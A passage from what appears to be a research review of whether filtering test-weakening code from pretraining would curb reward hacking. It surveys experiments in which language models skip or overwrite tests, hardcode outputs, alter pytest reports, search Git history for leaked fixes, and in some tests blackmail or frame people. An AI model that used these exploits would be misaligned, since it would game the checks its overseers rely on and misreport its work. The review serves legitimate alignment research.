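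Khalifa and colleagues could also identify every hack by checking the arithmetic. No such check exists for a skipped test in a code repository, where the reason for skipping it may not be recorded. The researchers didn't try an imperfect filter on the same data. A filter with 45% recall would have left about 100 of the 190 hacks in place, and these results don't show whether that would have been few enough.

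### How examples shape the exploit

The examples also seem to determine how a model cheats. After being fine-tuned on o4-mini's answers, Qwen2.5-7B changed the test file in nearly all of its hacks, usually by removing the check. Qwen2.5-3B, which had no examples to copy, always changed the target instead, such as by replacing 57 with 175 in the problem above.

Khalifa and colleagues infer that the examples taught a particular way to cheat. This is plausible because o4-mini's hacks included rewriting the check. However, the researchers compared two different models, so some of the difference may come from the models. If the inference is right, a filter for test-weakening code could change which exploits appear without eliminating reward hacking. Qwen2.5-3B still cheated in about 60% of its answers with the exploit it had found.

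Cheating also spread to other tasks in a different form. Khalifa and colleagues gave their trained models HumanEval problems in the same two-file layout, with some of the tests visible, and used a language model to judge which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. The share judged to be cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models mostly hardcoded answers to the visible tests, although the training had taught them to override the check.

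This could make a filter more or less effective than its recall suggests. If skipping tests and special-casing both come from a general tendency to cheat, removing examples of skipped tests might also make special-casing less common. But examples of special-casing that the filter missed might equally sustain that tendency.

### Exploits that models learned from documents

Other teams have described exploits to a model without demonstrating them. They use synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on invented articles, papers or blog posts that treat a claim as fact.

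In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a Claude model on documents about exploits and then ran reinforcement learning in Anthropic's own coding environments, where the model learned to use the exploits. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to find any exploits without the documents or a prompt describing them. MacDiarmid and colleagues also mixed the documents with ordinary pretraining text in various proportions. The lowest share that Jose and Stastny (2026) mention in *Shallow Beliefs* is 1% of documents describing reward hacking.

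Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced the experiment with open models. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on their 70,000 invented documents, with no ordinary text mixed in, and then briefly instruction-tuned them. The models clearly learned the information in the documents. When asked general questions about reward hacking, they mentioned one of the three specific exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for models not trained on the documents.

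Before reinforcement learning, the models trained on documents describing the exploits hacked very rarely without a hint in the prompt, and the original models never did. Reinforcement learning then increased hacking in both Olmo models, in both runs that Golechha and colleagues did for each. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack from the documents alone, but both did when the prompt also described the exploits.

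To get even the Olmo models to learn the exploit, Golechha and colleagues had to sample more attempts per problem and loosen a limit on how much each update can raise the probability of a rare token. The discovery formula explains the first change, since more attempts give a rare exploit more chances to appear. They also switched to much harder problems, on which honest attempts rarely earn any reward.

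Their comparison runs had the exploits disabled, so those runs don't show whether Olmo would have found the exploits without reading about them. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on difficult programming problems for 500 steps. The test runner had the same three weaknesses as in Golechha and colleagues' environments. One set of models read about the exploits in the prompt, while the other learned about them beforehand from some 47,000 invented documents and got a prompt that didn't mention them.

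All four models learned to hack, whether the exploits were given in the prompt or in documents. With the exploits in the prompt, nearly every program that passed was a hack, and telling the model not to cheat only delayed and somewhat reduced the hacking. The results with documents varied more. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the program early with a success status, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly altered the test report, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B hacked later and less often than the others. Llama-3.1-8B is the same size and version as the model that resisted Khalifa and colleagues' examples, so that resistance wasn't general.

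Hu and colleagues used different starting models and different numbers of attempts in the prompt and document settings, so their results don't show that prompts are more powerful than documents. A more useful comparison is with versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B that went through reinforcement learning without either kind of description. Those models rarely passed even the exploitable tests. In this environment, then, 500 steps of trial and error were not enough for models to discover the exploits without prior exposure to them.

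The documents repeatedly described the exploits as misaligned behaviour that developers worry about, but the models still learned to use them once the tests rewarded it. Relabelling a skipped test with a critical comment might likewise draw attention to the trick without discouraging it. The risk is probably smaller for skipped tests, which every code model has already learned about, than for an obscure way of altering pytest's reports.

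Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The reinforcement learning problems that followed had deliberately incorrect tests, and the prompt named the exploits whether or not the model had been trained on the documents. Nearly every run with the documents was hacking within 10 to 15 steps, while hacking started later in runs without them and some never learned to hack. Runs that learned to hack reached a hacking rate of about 100% with or without the documents.

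So the documents affected how soon hacking started and how many runs it started in, but not how far it went. Removing such documents might prevent hacking in some runs and only delay it in others. But the runs lasted only 24 steps, so some that showed no hacking might have developed it with more training. The incorrect tests also made it impossible to earn the reward without hacking, so a model could not learn the task properly before hacking began.

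### Finding exploits without a seed

Other attempts to produce reward hacking by reinforcement learning alone have had mixed results. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models on about 750 coding problems covering its 26 kinds of exploit, each with a hint. It tried both single attempts and repeated attempts with feedback, and varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

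In one run, the gap between scores on the exploitable tests and scores on a secure set grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Even that gap overstates the hacking, because some of it came from buggy programs that passed a weak test by accident.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploits and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to cheat, but the examples had made only GPT-OSS inclined to do so unprompted. When asked to look for exploits, each model found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited less than 5%.

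This fits Khalifa and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-8B didn't hack until they had fine-tuned it on cheating examples. But Qwen 3 models don't always need seeding, since they learned to hack without it in the two environments used for *SimHack*. In one, the model can define its own `run_tests()`, as in the benchmark described earlier. In the other, the prompt shows example tests, and passing those earns the full reward. At first, buggy programs that passed the examples were common there and blatant hardcoding was much rarer, but hardcoding eventually took over. An exploit that a filter has made rare could also take over.

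Yudelson and Ivanov provide the clearest evidence that models can learn reward hacking without a seed. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 in a varied set of exploitable coding environments, without documents or hints about the exploits. Both models found exploits fairly easily, with some help from a curriculum designed to encourage exploration. GPT-OSS 120B was among the models that failed to learn hacking from Golechha and colleagues' documents, so the environment seems to have mattered more than the seed, at least for this model.

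A filter for test-weakening code would target several of the exploits. In one environment, Kimi's most common hack was to hardcode the expected outputs, and GPT-OSS often overwrote the tests. In another environment, GPT-OSS changed the test configuration to skip every test. Other exploits, such as replacing the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success, had no obvious counterpart in human code.

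However, GPT-OSS and Kimi had already been through reinforcement learning, and each may have learned to cheat during its developer's training. For this reason, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses models from late 2024, before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a standard part of post-training. According to the paper, this earlier training in later models could interact with the hacking or hide it. Qwen2.5-3B, a 2024 model that hacked without seeding in Khalifa and colleagues' work, is therefore better evidence than GPT-OSS or Kimi that a model can discover hacks during reinforcement learning. But older models have also been exposed to public code.

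### The case for leaky training environments

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Yuntao Gui argues instead that models learn to look for answers by training in reinforcement learning environments that accidentally contain them. If so, cleaning the pretraining corpus would not remove the source of the habit, and developers should repair their environments.

Gui gave nine finished models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. The models could read the project but not change it. The sandbox had no network access, and Gui had removed every trace of the later versions that contained the fixes. Eight of the nine models still searched for the answer on at least some tasks. They looked through the version history for later commits, Git's internal storage for deleted commits, and the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the source code. They usually began with an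 honest attempt and started searching when they got stuck. The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, did almost none of this searching.

The models kept searching even though nothing in the sandbox had ever rewarded it, which is good evidence that they already had the habit. Gui also gave every model the same tools and instructions, so differences between models are more likely to reflect their training. One model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project at an earlier commit and that the fix might still be there.

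None of this shows which stage of training is responsible. Gui tested only finished models and ran no training experiment. Different models used similar sequences of commands, which is consistent with training in similar leaky environments, but they could also have learned the commands from Git's documentation or from one another's outputs. A model could have learned how benchmarks work from blogs and GitHub, where people have discussed the same leak since 2025. Checking whether somebody has already fixed a bug is also normal engineering. Gui acknowledges this difficulty in one task about a broken build, where searching the installed packages was probably legitimate.

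Claude's behaviour is some evidence for Gui's view. Claude was presumably trained on much of the same public material as the other models, so that material alone can't produce the habit in a finished model, and something in post-training must matter. But the result would look the same if pretraining had created the habit and Claude's post-training had suppressed it.

Developers' reports are more useful because they describe what happened during training. In early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), models earned rewards by retrieving fixes from Git history and copying finished code from leftover build folders. *MiMo-V2.6* explains that developers can leak the correct patch by building a project with it applied and leaving the resulting files behind. MiMo-V2.6-Flash was also among the models that searched for answers in Gui's sandbox. These reports make it very plausible that training in environments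 that leak answers strengthens models' habit of searching for them.

Leaky environments don't explain the first attempt, because reinforcement learning can reward a search of the Git history only after some rollout has tried one. That rollout draws on whatever the model learned earlier. Pretraining could supply the occasional attempt and a leaky environment could make such attempts common, in which case both accounts would be right. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train some copies of the same early checkpoint in leaky environments and others in sealed ones, then test all the copies and the original in a sandbox like Gui's.

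Gui's experiment has little bearing on test-weakening code. The models couldn't edit any files, so they couldn't skip a test or remove an assertion.

### How the seeds differ from human code

The table shows how all of these seeds differ from the code that a pretraining filter would target. The entry for human code is based on the assumption that evasive examples are rare, because nobody has measured their share of a large corpus.

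| Seed | When the model read it | Share of the training data at that stage | Format | Shows or describes the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Just before reinforcement learning | 1.2% to 20% | Answers to the same task | Shows |
| EleutherAI | Fine-tuning of a finished model | 100% | Answers to similar coding problems | Shows |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Continued pretraining | 1% in one mixture | Invented documents | Describes |
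| Golechha and colleagues | Just before instruction tuning | 100% | Invented documents | Describes |
| Hu and colleagues | Just before instruction tuning | 100% | Invented documents | Describes |
| Jose and Stastny | After instruction tuning | 50% | Invented documents | Describes |
| Human test-weakening code | Pretraining and midtraining | Probably far below 1% | Files, commits and pull requests | Shows |

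The seeding experiments probably exaggerate the danger of test-weakening code written by humans, because they concentrate documents about exploits shortly before reinforcement learning. That leaves little training in between for the model to forget an exploit, whereas trillions of other tokens follow a skipped test seen early in pretraining.

A large corpus may still contain more tokens of test-weakening code than any of these seeds, though. If such code made up one token in 100,000 of a 30-trillion-token corpus, that would be 300 million tokens, twice as many as Golechha and colleagues used in training on their documents. Whether this matters depends on whether the effect comes from the number of such tokens or from their share of the training data. That is unsettled, but the comparison between the two experiments on Llama-3.2-3B suggests that the share matters more.

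Khalifa and colleagues' seed examples also had a more favourable format than commits, because they used the same instructions and the same two files as the later task. The model only had to repeat a familiar answer. To learn from a commit, a model has to apply what a programmer did in one project to its own behaviour as an assistant in another. The invented documents show that models can generalise even further, from reading prose to writing code, but GPT-OSS did not.

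Results with GPT-OSS 20B also suggest that demonstrating exploits may teach a model to hack more effectively than describing them. The model became more prone to cheating after training on only 371 demonstrations, and it used exploits they hadn't covered. The same model didn't hack after training on tens of thousands of documents describing exploits, even with reinforcement learning afterwards. This evidence is weak because the two experiments used different problems and only EleutherAI's included hints. If the difference holds up, it is a reason to worry about human code, which consists of demonstrations.

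Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison without any training, by showing hacks to models that had never learned to use them. Given ten programs from a hacking model as references, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the exploit in 85% of its answers if it was a file that altered the test report, but in only 19% if it was a bare command to exit. They suggest this is because the file looks like reusable test equipment. Llama-3.3-70B never copied the file from the references, yet it hacked on 16% of problems when another model's written plan proposed doing so, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The plan concerned the problem the model was solving, while the references came from other problems, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that whether references or plans spread hacks more effectively varies between models, and that an exploit spreads more easily when it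 resembles ordinary engineering, as skipped tests very closely do.

The invented documents also taught models about exploits that were largely new to most of them, whereas code models can already skip a test. Countdown-Code is a closer parallel, because a model needs no special knowledge to make a function return `True`. The o4-mini answers added the idea of doing this when an honest solution doesn't work, and a model might learn the same idea from a programmer who skips a failing test.

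## Whether changes to pretraining data survive later training

In most of the seeding experiments, the model learned about exploits shortly before reinforcement learning. Pretraining data is filtered much earlier, so the filter's effect has to last through midtraining and supervised fine-tuning until the model is trained with a test suite that rewards cheating.

Later training can erase the effect of changing pretraining data by teaching the model other things or by rewarding the behaviour that the developer wanted to prevent. Most of the relevant experiments cover only the first case, and an effect that survives it might still disappear if later training rewards that behaviour.

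### Filtering out stories about misbehaving AI

The largest experiment of this kind filtered text about AI instead of code. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues at Geodesic Research, a non-profit lab in Cambridge, UK, tested whether training a model on text about deceptive or power-seeking AI systems makes it more likely to act like one. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI.

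The filter used a word list to flag any document that named an AI lab or a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". It was meant to catch all 230 labelled examples, even if that meant many false alarms. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. One flagged midtraining document was part of a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free networking course.

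Tice and colleagues trained other models on the unfiltered data plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. One set of these documents shows an AI behaving well in a high-stakes situation, and the other shows it behaving badly. They then post-trained every model the same way, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers.

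To measure the effect, they wrote 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. One question asks whether the model would design its successor to serve its developers' goals or its own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option on the questions that had matching invented documents.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
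| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, with good AI behaviour added | 9% | 13% |
| Filtered, with good AI behaviour added | 4% | 16% |
| Unfiltered, with bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 27% |

Filtering lowered the rate by 14 percentage points before post-training but by only 4 afterwards, because post-training improved the unfiltered model while the filtered one stayed the same. The remaining gap depends on the prompt, and was about 10 points when the prompt told the models that they were AI assistants. Adding documents that show good behaviour had a much larger effect than filtering, and for models trained on those documents, the extra benefit of filtering largely vanished after post-training.

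Surprisingly, the model in the last row, which was trained on documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining, ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. When they added the same kind of documents only in midtraining, the finished model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. If early exposure helps, filtering out test-weakening code could make a model harder to correct later. But they trained only one model on each mixture, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

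The timing of a change doesn't give a simple rule about its durability either, so a developer can't assume that an early change will last longer than a late one. The final rate was 13% when good behaviour was added throughout training, 24% when the documents were added only in midtraining, and 15% when they were added only in a short stage after midtraining. But when Minder and colleagues also gave their models identical post-training, the reflections that started at the beginning of pretraining worked best on moral dilemmas.

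None of this post-training included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so it provides little evidence about test suites. Two further experiments by Tice and colleagues are more informative. In one, they fine-tuned the finished models on another 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python unrelated to the misaligned behaviour, and the models kept roughly the same rates of misaligned choices. In the other, they fine-tuned the models on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, and every model became broadly misaligned, regardless of its pretraining data.

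### Adding reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini. OpenAI midtrained one copy on about 340 million tokens depicting good AI behaviour and another on a similar amount depicting bad behaviour, and gave a third copy neither. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. None had safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

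On the two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In ordinary conversations, the model trained on documents about good AI behaviour and the one trained on documents about bad AI behaviour scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model with no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have mattered more than whether the AI in them behaved well.

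Average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tests, where the model uses tools to carry out a task. These tests include impossible coding tasks, the study's closest measure of test gaming, which a model can pass only by cheating. Some require an unachievable running time or an impossibly short program, and others require a machine-learning score so high that the model would have to train on the test data. OpenAI reports that its agentic tests did not cleanly separate the three models. The individual differences it mentions were on other tests and went in both directions.

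This is discouraging for attempts to prevent test gaming with stories about virtuous AI, but it is weaker evidence against filtering code. OpenAI added text after pretraining and removed nothing. The added text was about AI systems facing dilemmas and didn't systematically demonstrate how to respond to a failing test. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may be too few and that changes made earlier in training might last longer. It doesn't say whether any of its training environments rewarded cheating, but scores on nearly all the conversation tests improved during reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if the environments had rewarded a lot of misconduct.

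Anthropic had better results with different text, training Claude on documents about Claude's constitution (a written statement of its intended values) and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Alignment improved, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. The documents may have been better suited to the purpose, since they explained the values Anthropic wanted Claude to have. But Geodesic Research points out that Anthropic did not emulate an adversarial reinforcement learning pipeline, which would put pressure on those values.

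Geodesic thinks nobody has seriously tested how much a good starting point helps a model resist such pressure. It is now preparing large open models in various ways, then training them with agentic reinforcement learning. Young, one of its researchers, says the project targets an early form of gaming the training process, which the group predicts reinforcement learning will favour. A result from that project would bear much more directly on filtering than the two-option questions do.

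### A difference that disappeared and came back

An older study more closely matches the training sequence in which a filter would be used. In January 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic (not the team that trained Gemma and Qwen models on invented documents) wrote two sets of documents about Claude. One set describes Claude exploiting its reward function whenever it can, and the other describes it always following the user's intent and never hacking. They trained copies of a small Claude model, Haiku, on 150 million tokens of the first set or 92 million of the second.

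The researchers first gave the models a very light form of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of the answer. They then gave the models easy Python problems along with the grading code, which included comments explaining that a submitted program could overwrite the test function. The model trained without extra documents tried this in 0.02% of its answers. The rate was 0.01% for the model trained on documents about a Claude that doesn't hack, and 0.09% for the model trained on documents about a Claude that does. Only this last model ever succeeded, in 0.03% of its answers.

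Even the lowest of these rates would produce attempts in nearly every step of a run as large as Xiaomi's. In a smaller run with 256 rollouts a step, the first attempt would come after about 39 steps at a rate of 0.01% and about 4 steps at 0.09%. The documents could therefore have a large effect on when the first attempt occurs in a small experiment, but almost none in a production run.

Hu and colleagues then replaced the light training with realistic post-training, either supervised fine-tuning on conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Afterwards, the rate at which the models overwrote tests was indistinguishable from zero. Some milder effects survived, such as a greater or smaller tendency to flatter the user's political views. These were larger and more common after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues think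 this is because supervised fine-tuning trains the model on answers written by others, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own. By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning on code may preserve habits from pretraining better than supervised fine-tuning does.

After supervised fine-tuning, the models showed hardly any reasoning about reward, whichever documents they had been trained on. Hu and colleagues found that the documents still affected how these models responded to further training. They trained them in a toy environment where the grader accepted both honest solutions and solutions that only technically met the request. All the models hacked more, and those trained earlier on documents about Claude hacking also reasoned about maximising reward far more often than the others.

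This result is the most relevant to the filtering proposal because it includes all the training stages in the right order. The developers changed the data, ordinary post-training hid the difference, and training on a flawed reward then brought it out again. A filtered and an unfiltered model could therefore have the same exploit rate after fine-tuning and still behave differently in reinforcement learning. In the simple growth model, the data would have changed how quickly the exploit spreads but not its starting rate, p0. Measuring p0 would miss this effect, as it would have in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments.

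Near-zero test overwriting after post-training is not very reassuring, because the model may still have the tendency but not have encountered a situation that triggers it.

Hu and colleagues report a difference in the models' written reasoning, but they don't report that the documents led to more hacking than the other models learned. The tasks, such as writing a glowing review of a phone, didn't involve test suites. A document stating that Claude always hacks is also a much more explicit lesson than a skipped test in a repository.

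Later work makes it more plausible that pretraining data can affect what a model learns from later examples. Anthropic researchers reported in May 2026 that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour were used in their midtraining.

### Accepting the hacks and changing what they mean

The proposals so far are meant to keep a model from cheating. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs*, an online post, instead proposes limiting the damage if the model learns to cheat anyway, by adding documents about AI systems that exploit flawed rewards in training but otherwise behave well.

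The damage in question is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The post explains it with the idea that a pretrained model has learned many characters, or personas, from its training text, and that later training picks among them. Each hack is then evidence about which character the model is playing:

```text
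P(character | hack) ∝ P(hack | character) · P(character)
```

In a made-up example of how this could work, the added documents raise the prior probability from 1% to 10% for the character who hacks but is otherwise good.

| Character | Chance of hacking | Before a hack | After a hack | Before, with documents | After, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, never cheats on purpose | 0.1% | 90% | 2% | 81% | 1% |
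| Evil | 50% | 9% | 88% | 9% | 47% |
| Good, but hacks rewards | 50% | 1% | 10% | 10% | 52% |

Without the documents, a single hack makes the evil character by far the best explanation, whereas with them the harmless explanation is slightly more likely. The post's author acknowledges that the documents might also make a model hack earlier and more often. In a reply to a comment, the author says that developers should still train models to resist hacking and treat the documents as a fallback, and thinks that models will probably find hacks by exploration anyway.

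The documents that Jose and Stastny wrote in defence of reward hacking amount to a version of this proposal applied later in training. They changed the Llama model's stated views, so the treatment would have looked successful if judged only by interviewing the model. The model approved of reward hacking when asked directly, kept that view in debates and under hostile prompts, and rated its own hacks more favourably.

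After reinforcement learning, however, the documents made the spread from hacking to wider misconduct worse. Jose and Stastny tested whether the models that had learned to hack would also do things such as blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for a financial offence. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, hacking runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and those without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents also sped up the hacking itself, as the post had warned. Stating in the prompt during training that hacking was acceptable (inoculation prompting) prevented the spread.

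Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override an association the model already had. Pretraining presumably links reward hacking with bad AI, and 200 million tokens of reassurance may even have strengthened that link by mentioning the subject so often. To test this, they wrote documents linking reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a link the model did not already have. After the same reinforcement learning, the model judged actions by their consequences in many more of its answers to ethical questions. A model that learned to hack without the documents showed no such increase.

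If associations learned early in pretraining are hard to override later, the stage at which a developer filters or relabels test-weakening code matters. Critical comments added in midtraining would have to override an association between failing tests and skipping them that the model had already learned from a huge amount of code. A filter applied from the start of pretraining would stop much of that association from forming. This is a reasonable argument for filtering early, but it is extrapolated from a single model and a fairly small set of documents, and nobody has tested it on code.

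The distinction also helps explain a more successful experiment. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary, so that the token would have no earlier associations to override. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehave in a "quarantine" mode marked by the new token and behave normally otherwise. Then they trained the model to give dangerous advice with the new token in its prompt, and tested it without that token.

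After supervised fine-tuning, the model with special midtraining gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but no such midtraining. Its rate of wider misconduct was also lower, at 17% compared with 41%. The effect of the midtraining could also survive reinforcement learning that directly rewarded dangerous advice. Misconduct outside the marked mode stayed close to zero in every run with the most varied set of documents, but it spread in at least one run with each of the other sets.

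This comes closest to testing the idea, from the discussion of labels, of running reinforcement learning under the "bad" label and using the finished model under the "good" one. It shows that a label learned in midtraining can keep its meaning while training rewards the behaviour it marks. For this to work, the developer has to put the "bad" label in the prompt during reinforcement learning, and not only in the pretraining data.

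The separation was also incomplete. When O'Brien, Young and colleagues told the fine-tuned model in ordinary English that it was in "quarantine mode", without the special token, it gave dangerous advice 51% of the time. The word "sandbox" also raised the rate, to 38%, which is a problem because developers routinely run coding agents in sandboxes. The method did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion. More data did not reliably help, since 1.8 billion tokens of documents worked less well than 300 million. Overall, the method performed no better than an inoculation prompt.

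### A filter that did last

The strongest evidence that the effects of a pretraining filter can survive later training comes from filtering biology documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about topics such as dangerous viruses and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did far worse on questions about hazardous biology than a model trained on the unfiltered data, with no visible loss of unrelated ability.

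O'Brien, Casper and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 24,000 biology documents, with two passes totalling 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted relearning it. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One failed quickly even with fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

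Rewriting worked less well than removal. Adding false versions of the biology papers, written by another language model, to the last stage of training gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false papers often raised the models' scores, perhaps because they still made the models more familiar with the subject. Rewriting test-weakening code may have the same problem, although a repaired function is at least correct, unlike an invented fact about a virus.

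Although the filter had removed facts from the training data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use those facts well when given a passage containing the answer.

The results of O'Brien, Casper and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, whose filter lost most of its measured advantage after much gentler training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but does not work well for propensities, such as a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests. This could explain the difference. They also tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered web text, and these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning any better than models trained on unfiltered text.

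### Missing knowledge or a missing disposition

How well the effect of filtering out test-weakening code survives later training depends on whether the filter removes a model's knowledge of how to game tests or its disposition to do so. Later training will need a lot of data to rebuild the knowledge, but a few rewards may be enough to restore the disposition.

The exploits suggest a disposition to weaken tests rather than specialised knowledge. Skipping a test takes one line of code, and making the check in Countdown-Code always return `True` takes two. A competent programmer already knows enough to do either, so a filter could remove only examples of people using these methods to get past a failing test.

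The difference matters because a reward carries little information. A test suite gives the training algorithm only a pass or fail for each attempt. Suppose a task requires 20 facts that a model has never learned, and it has a one in four chance of guessing each. It would guess them all correctly about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. At 25,000 attempts per training step, one success would take about 44 million steps, far too many for reinforcement learning to succeed.

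Suppose a filter works extraordinarily well, making test skipping a thousand times rarer and cutting the starting exploit rate from 0.09% to 0.00009%. At the same scale, the first exploit would still appear after about 44 steps on average.

Each time training rewards a model for skipping a test, it strengthens a habit that carries over to other tasks. Facts do not transfer in this way, so learning about one virus teaches a model little about another.

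The experiments are consistent with this, though they differ too much to compare strictly. Training on about 24,000 biology documents did not restore what a filter had removed, whereas training on about 190 cheating answers, followed by reinforcement learning, made one of Khalifa and colleagues' models hack rewards habitually.

A serious objection to this argument is that even a simple exploit can fail to occur to a model. Without those 190 answers, the same model hardly hacked, although it could have written `return True` at any time. The 44-step calculation assumes that the model tries the exploit at a small but steady rate. If the true rate is closer to one in a trillion, lacking the disposition to try the exploit would prevent hacking as effectively as not knowing about it.

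That result supports cleaning the last examples before reinforcement learning more than it supports a pretraining filter, since pretraining had presumably included plenty of test-weakening code and the model still behaved honestly. A developer trying to reproduce it would start with the fine-tuning and midtraining data, where there are far fewer tokens to filter and the effect has to survive less later training.

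Some exploits do seem to depend more on knowledge. Altering a pytest report through a configuration file requires specific information about how pytest works, and defeating a particular grading program requires specific information about that program. The Gemma and Qwen models that had not been told about such exploits failed to discover them by trial and error. Filtering out the documents that explain these exploits could therefore have a lasting effect, much as it did in biology.

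But a coding agent can look up information it didn't learn in pretraining by opening the test runner's source code, reading the documentation installed with it, or searching the web if the environment allows that. The filtered biology models answered well once they had the right passage in context, and a repository contains many passages about its own tests. A filter for obscure exploits would therefore work best in environments where the model can't read the code that grades it.

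Using ordinary test skips, vacuous assertions and special-casing is better described as a disposition than as a piece of knowledge. The effect of filtering out such code could well survive ordinary fine-tuning, and might still make exploits spread more slowly once a reward favours them. But an environment that keeps rewarding them will probably restore the habit much faster than training on 305 million tokens of biology could restore a missing fact.

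## What the intervention would cost in capability

Cleaning the corpus could leave the model with fewer training tokens, or more repeated ones. The model might also get worse at writing and maintaining tests, where a skip or a mock is often the right choice, and at noticing when someone else has written code that games a test. The developer would also have to pay for classification, labelling and any retraining. The token loss is the easiest of these drawbacks to estimate and probably the least important.

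### Tokens lost

If the developer removes whole files, the loss is a simple product:

```text
tokens removed = corpus size × code's share of the corpus
                 × tests' share of the code × flagged share of the tests
```

For masking, the cost is this product times the offending tokens' share of a flagged file.

No lab seems to have published these shares for a large corpus, so the estimate needs assumptions. Suppose the corpus has 30 trillion tokens and 20% of them are code. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough guide to the share of tests, based on a dataset of Python functions from public code. Dropping tests and empty placeholder functions shrank the dataset from about 8 million functions to about 7 million, or by an eighth. The dataset already excluded functions without a written description, which probably include many tests, so 15% seems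 a fair guess for the share of code that is tests.

In the earlier worked example, a classifier flags 0.78% of test files and rules alone flag 3%. *Less Is More* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports shares of about that size for a related fault. Tests that exercise almost none of the code they are meant to test made up 0.77% of one Java dataset and 3.95% of another. Suppose also that 1% of the tokens in a flagged file are offending, such as 20 tokens in a file of 2,000.

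| Assumptions | Tokens in removed files | Share of code | Share of corpus | Tokens masked instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags 0.78% of tests | 7 billion | 0.12% | 0.02% | 70 million |
| Rules alone flag 3% of tests | 27 billion | 0.45% | 0.09% | 270 million |
| Pessimistic: tests are 30% of code, 4% flagged | 72 billion | 1.2% | 0.24% | 720 million |

Even the pessimistic estimate of data loss is small compared with what other filters have removed. *Alignment Pretraining* filtered out about 400 times the share in the first row and repeated other documents to make up the difference. After post-training, the model trained on filtered data averaged 48% on seven general benchmarks, compared with 49% for the model trained on unfiltered data.

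The loss is much larger as a share of the examples that teach a particular skill. Rules alone would remove only 3% of the test files, but that includes every file with a recognisable skip, vacuous assertion or suspicious mock, and most of those files are legitimate. The model would then have to learn when to skip a test from documentation and from whatever files the rules missed. With the classifier, 90% of the legitimate files would stay. The two filters differ by 20 billion tokens, which is a negligible part of 30 trillion training tokens but could determine whether the model learns to skip tests properly.

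### Computing and labour

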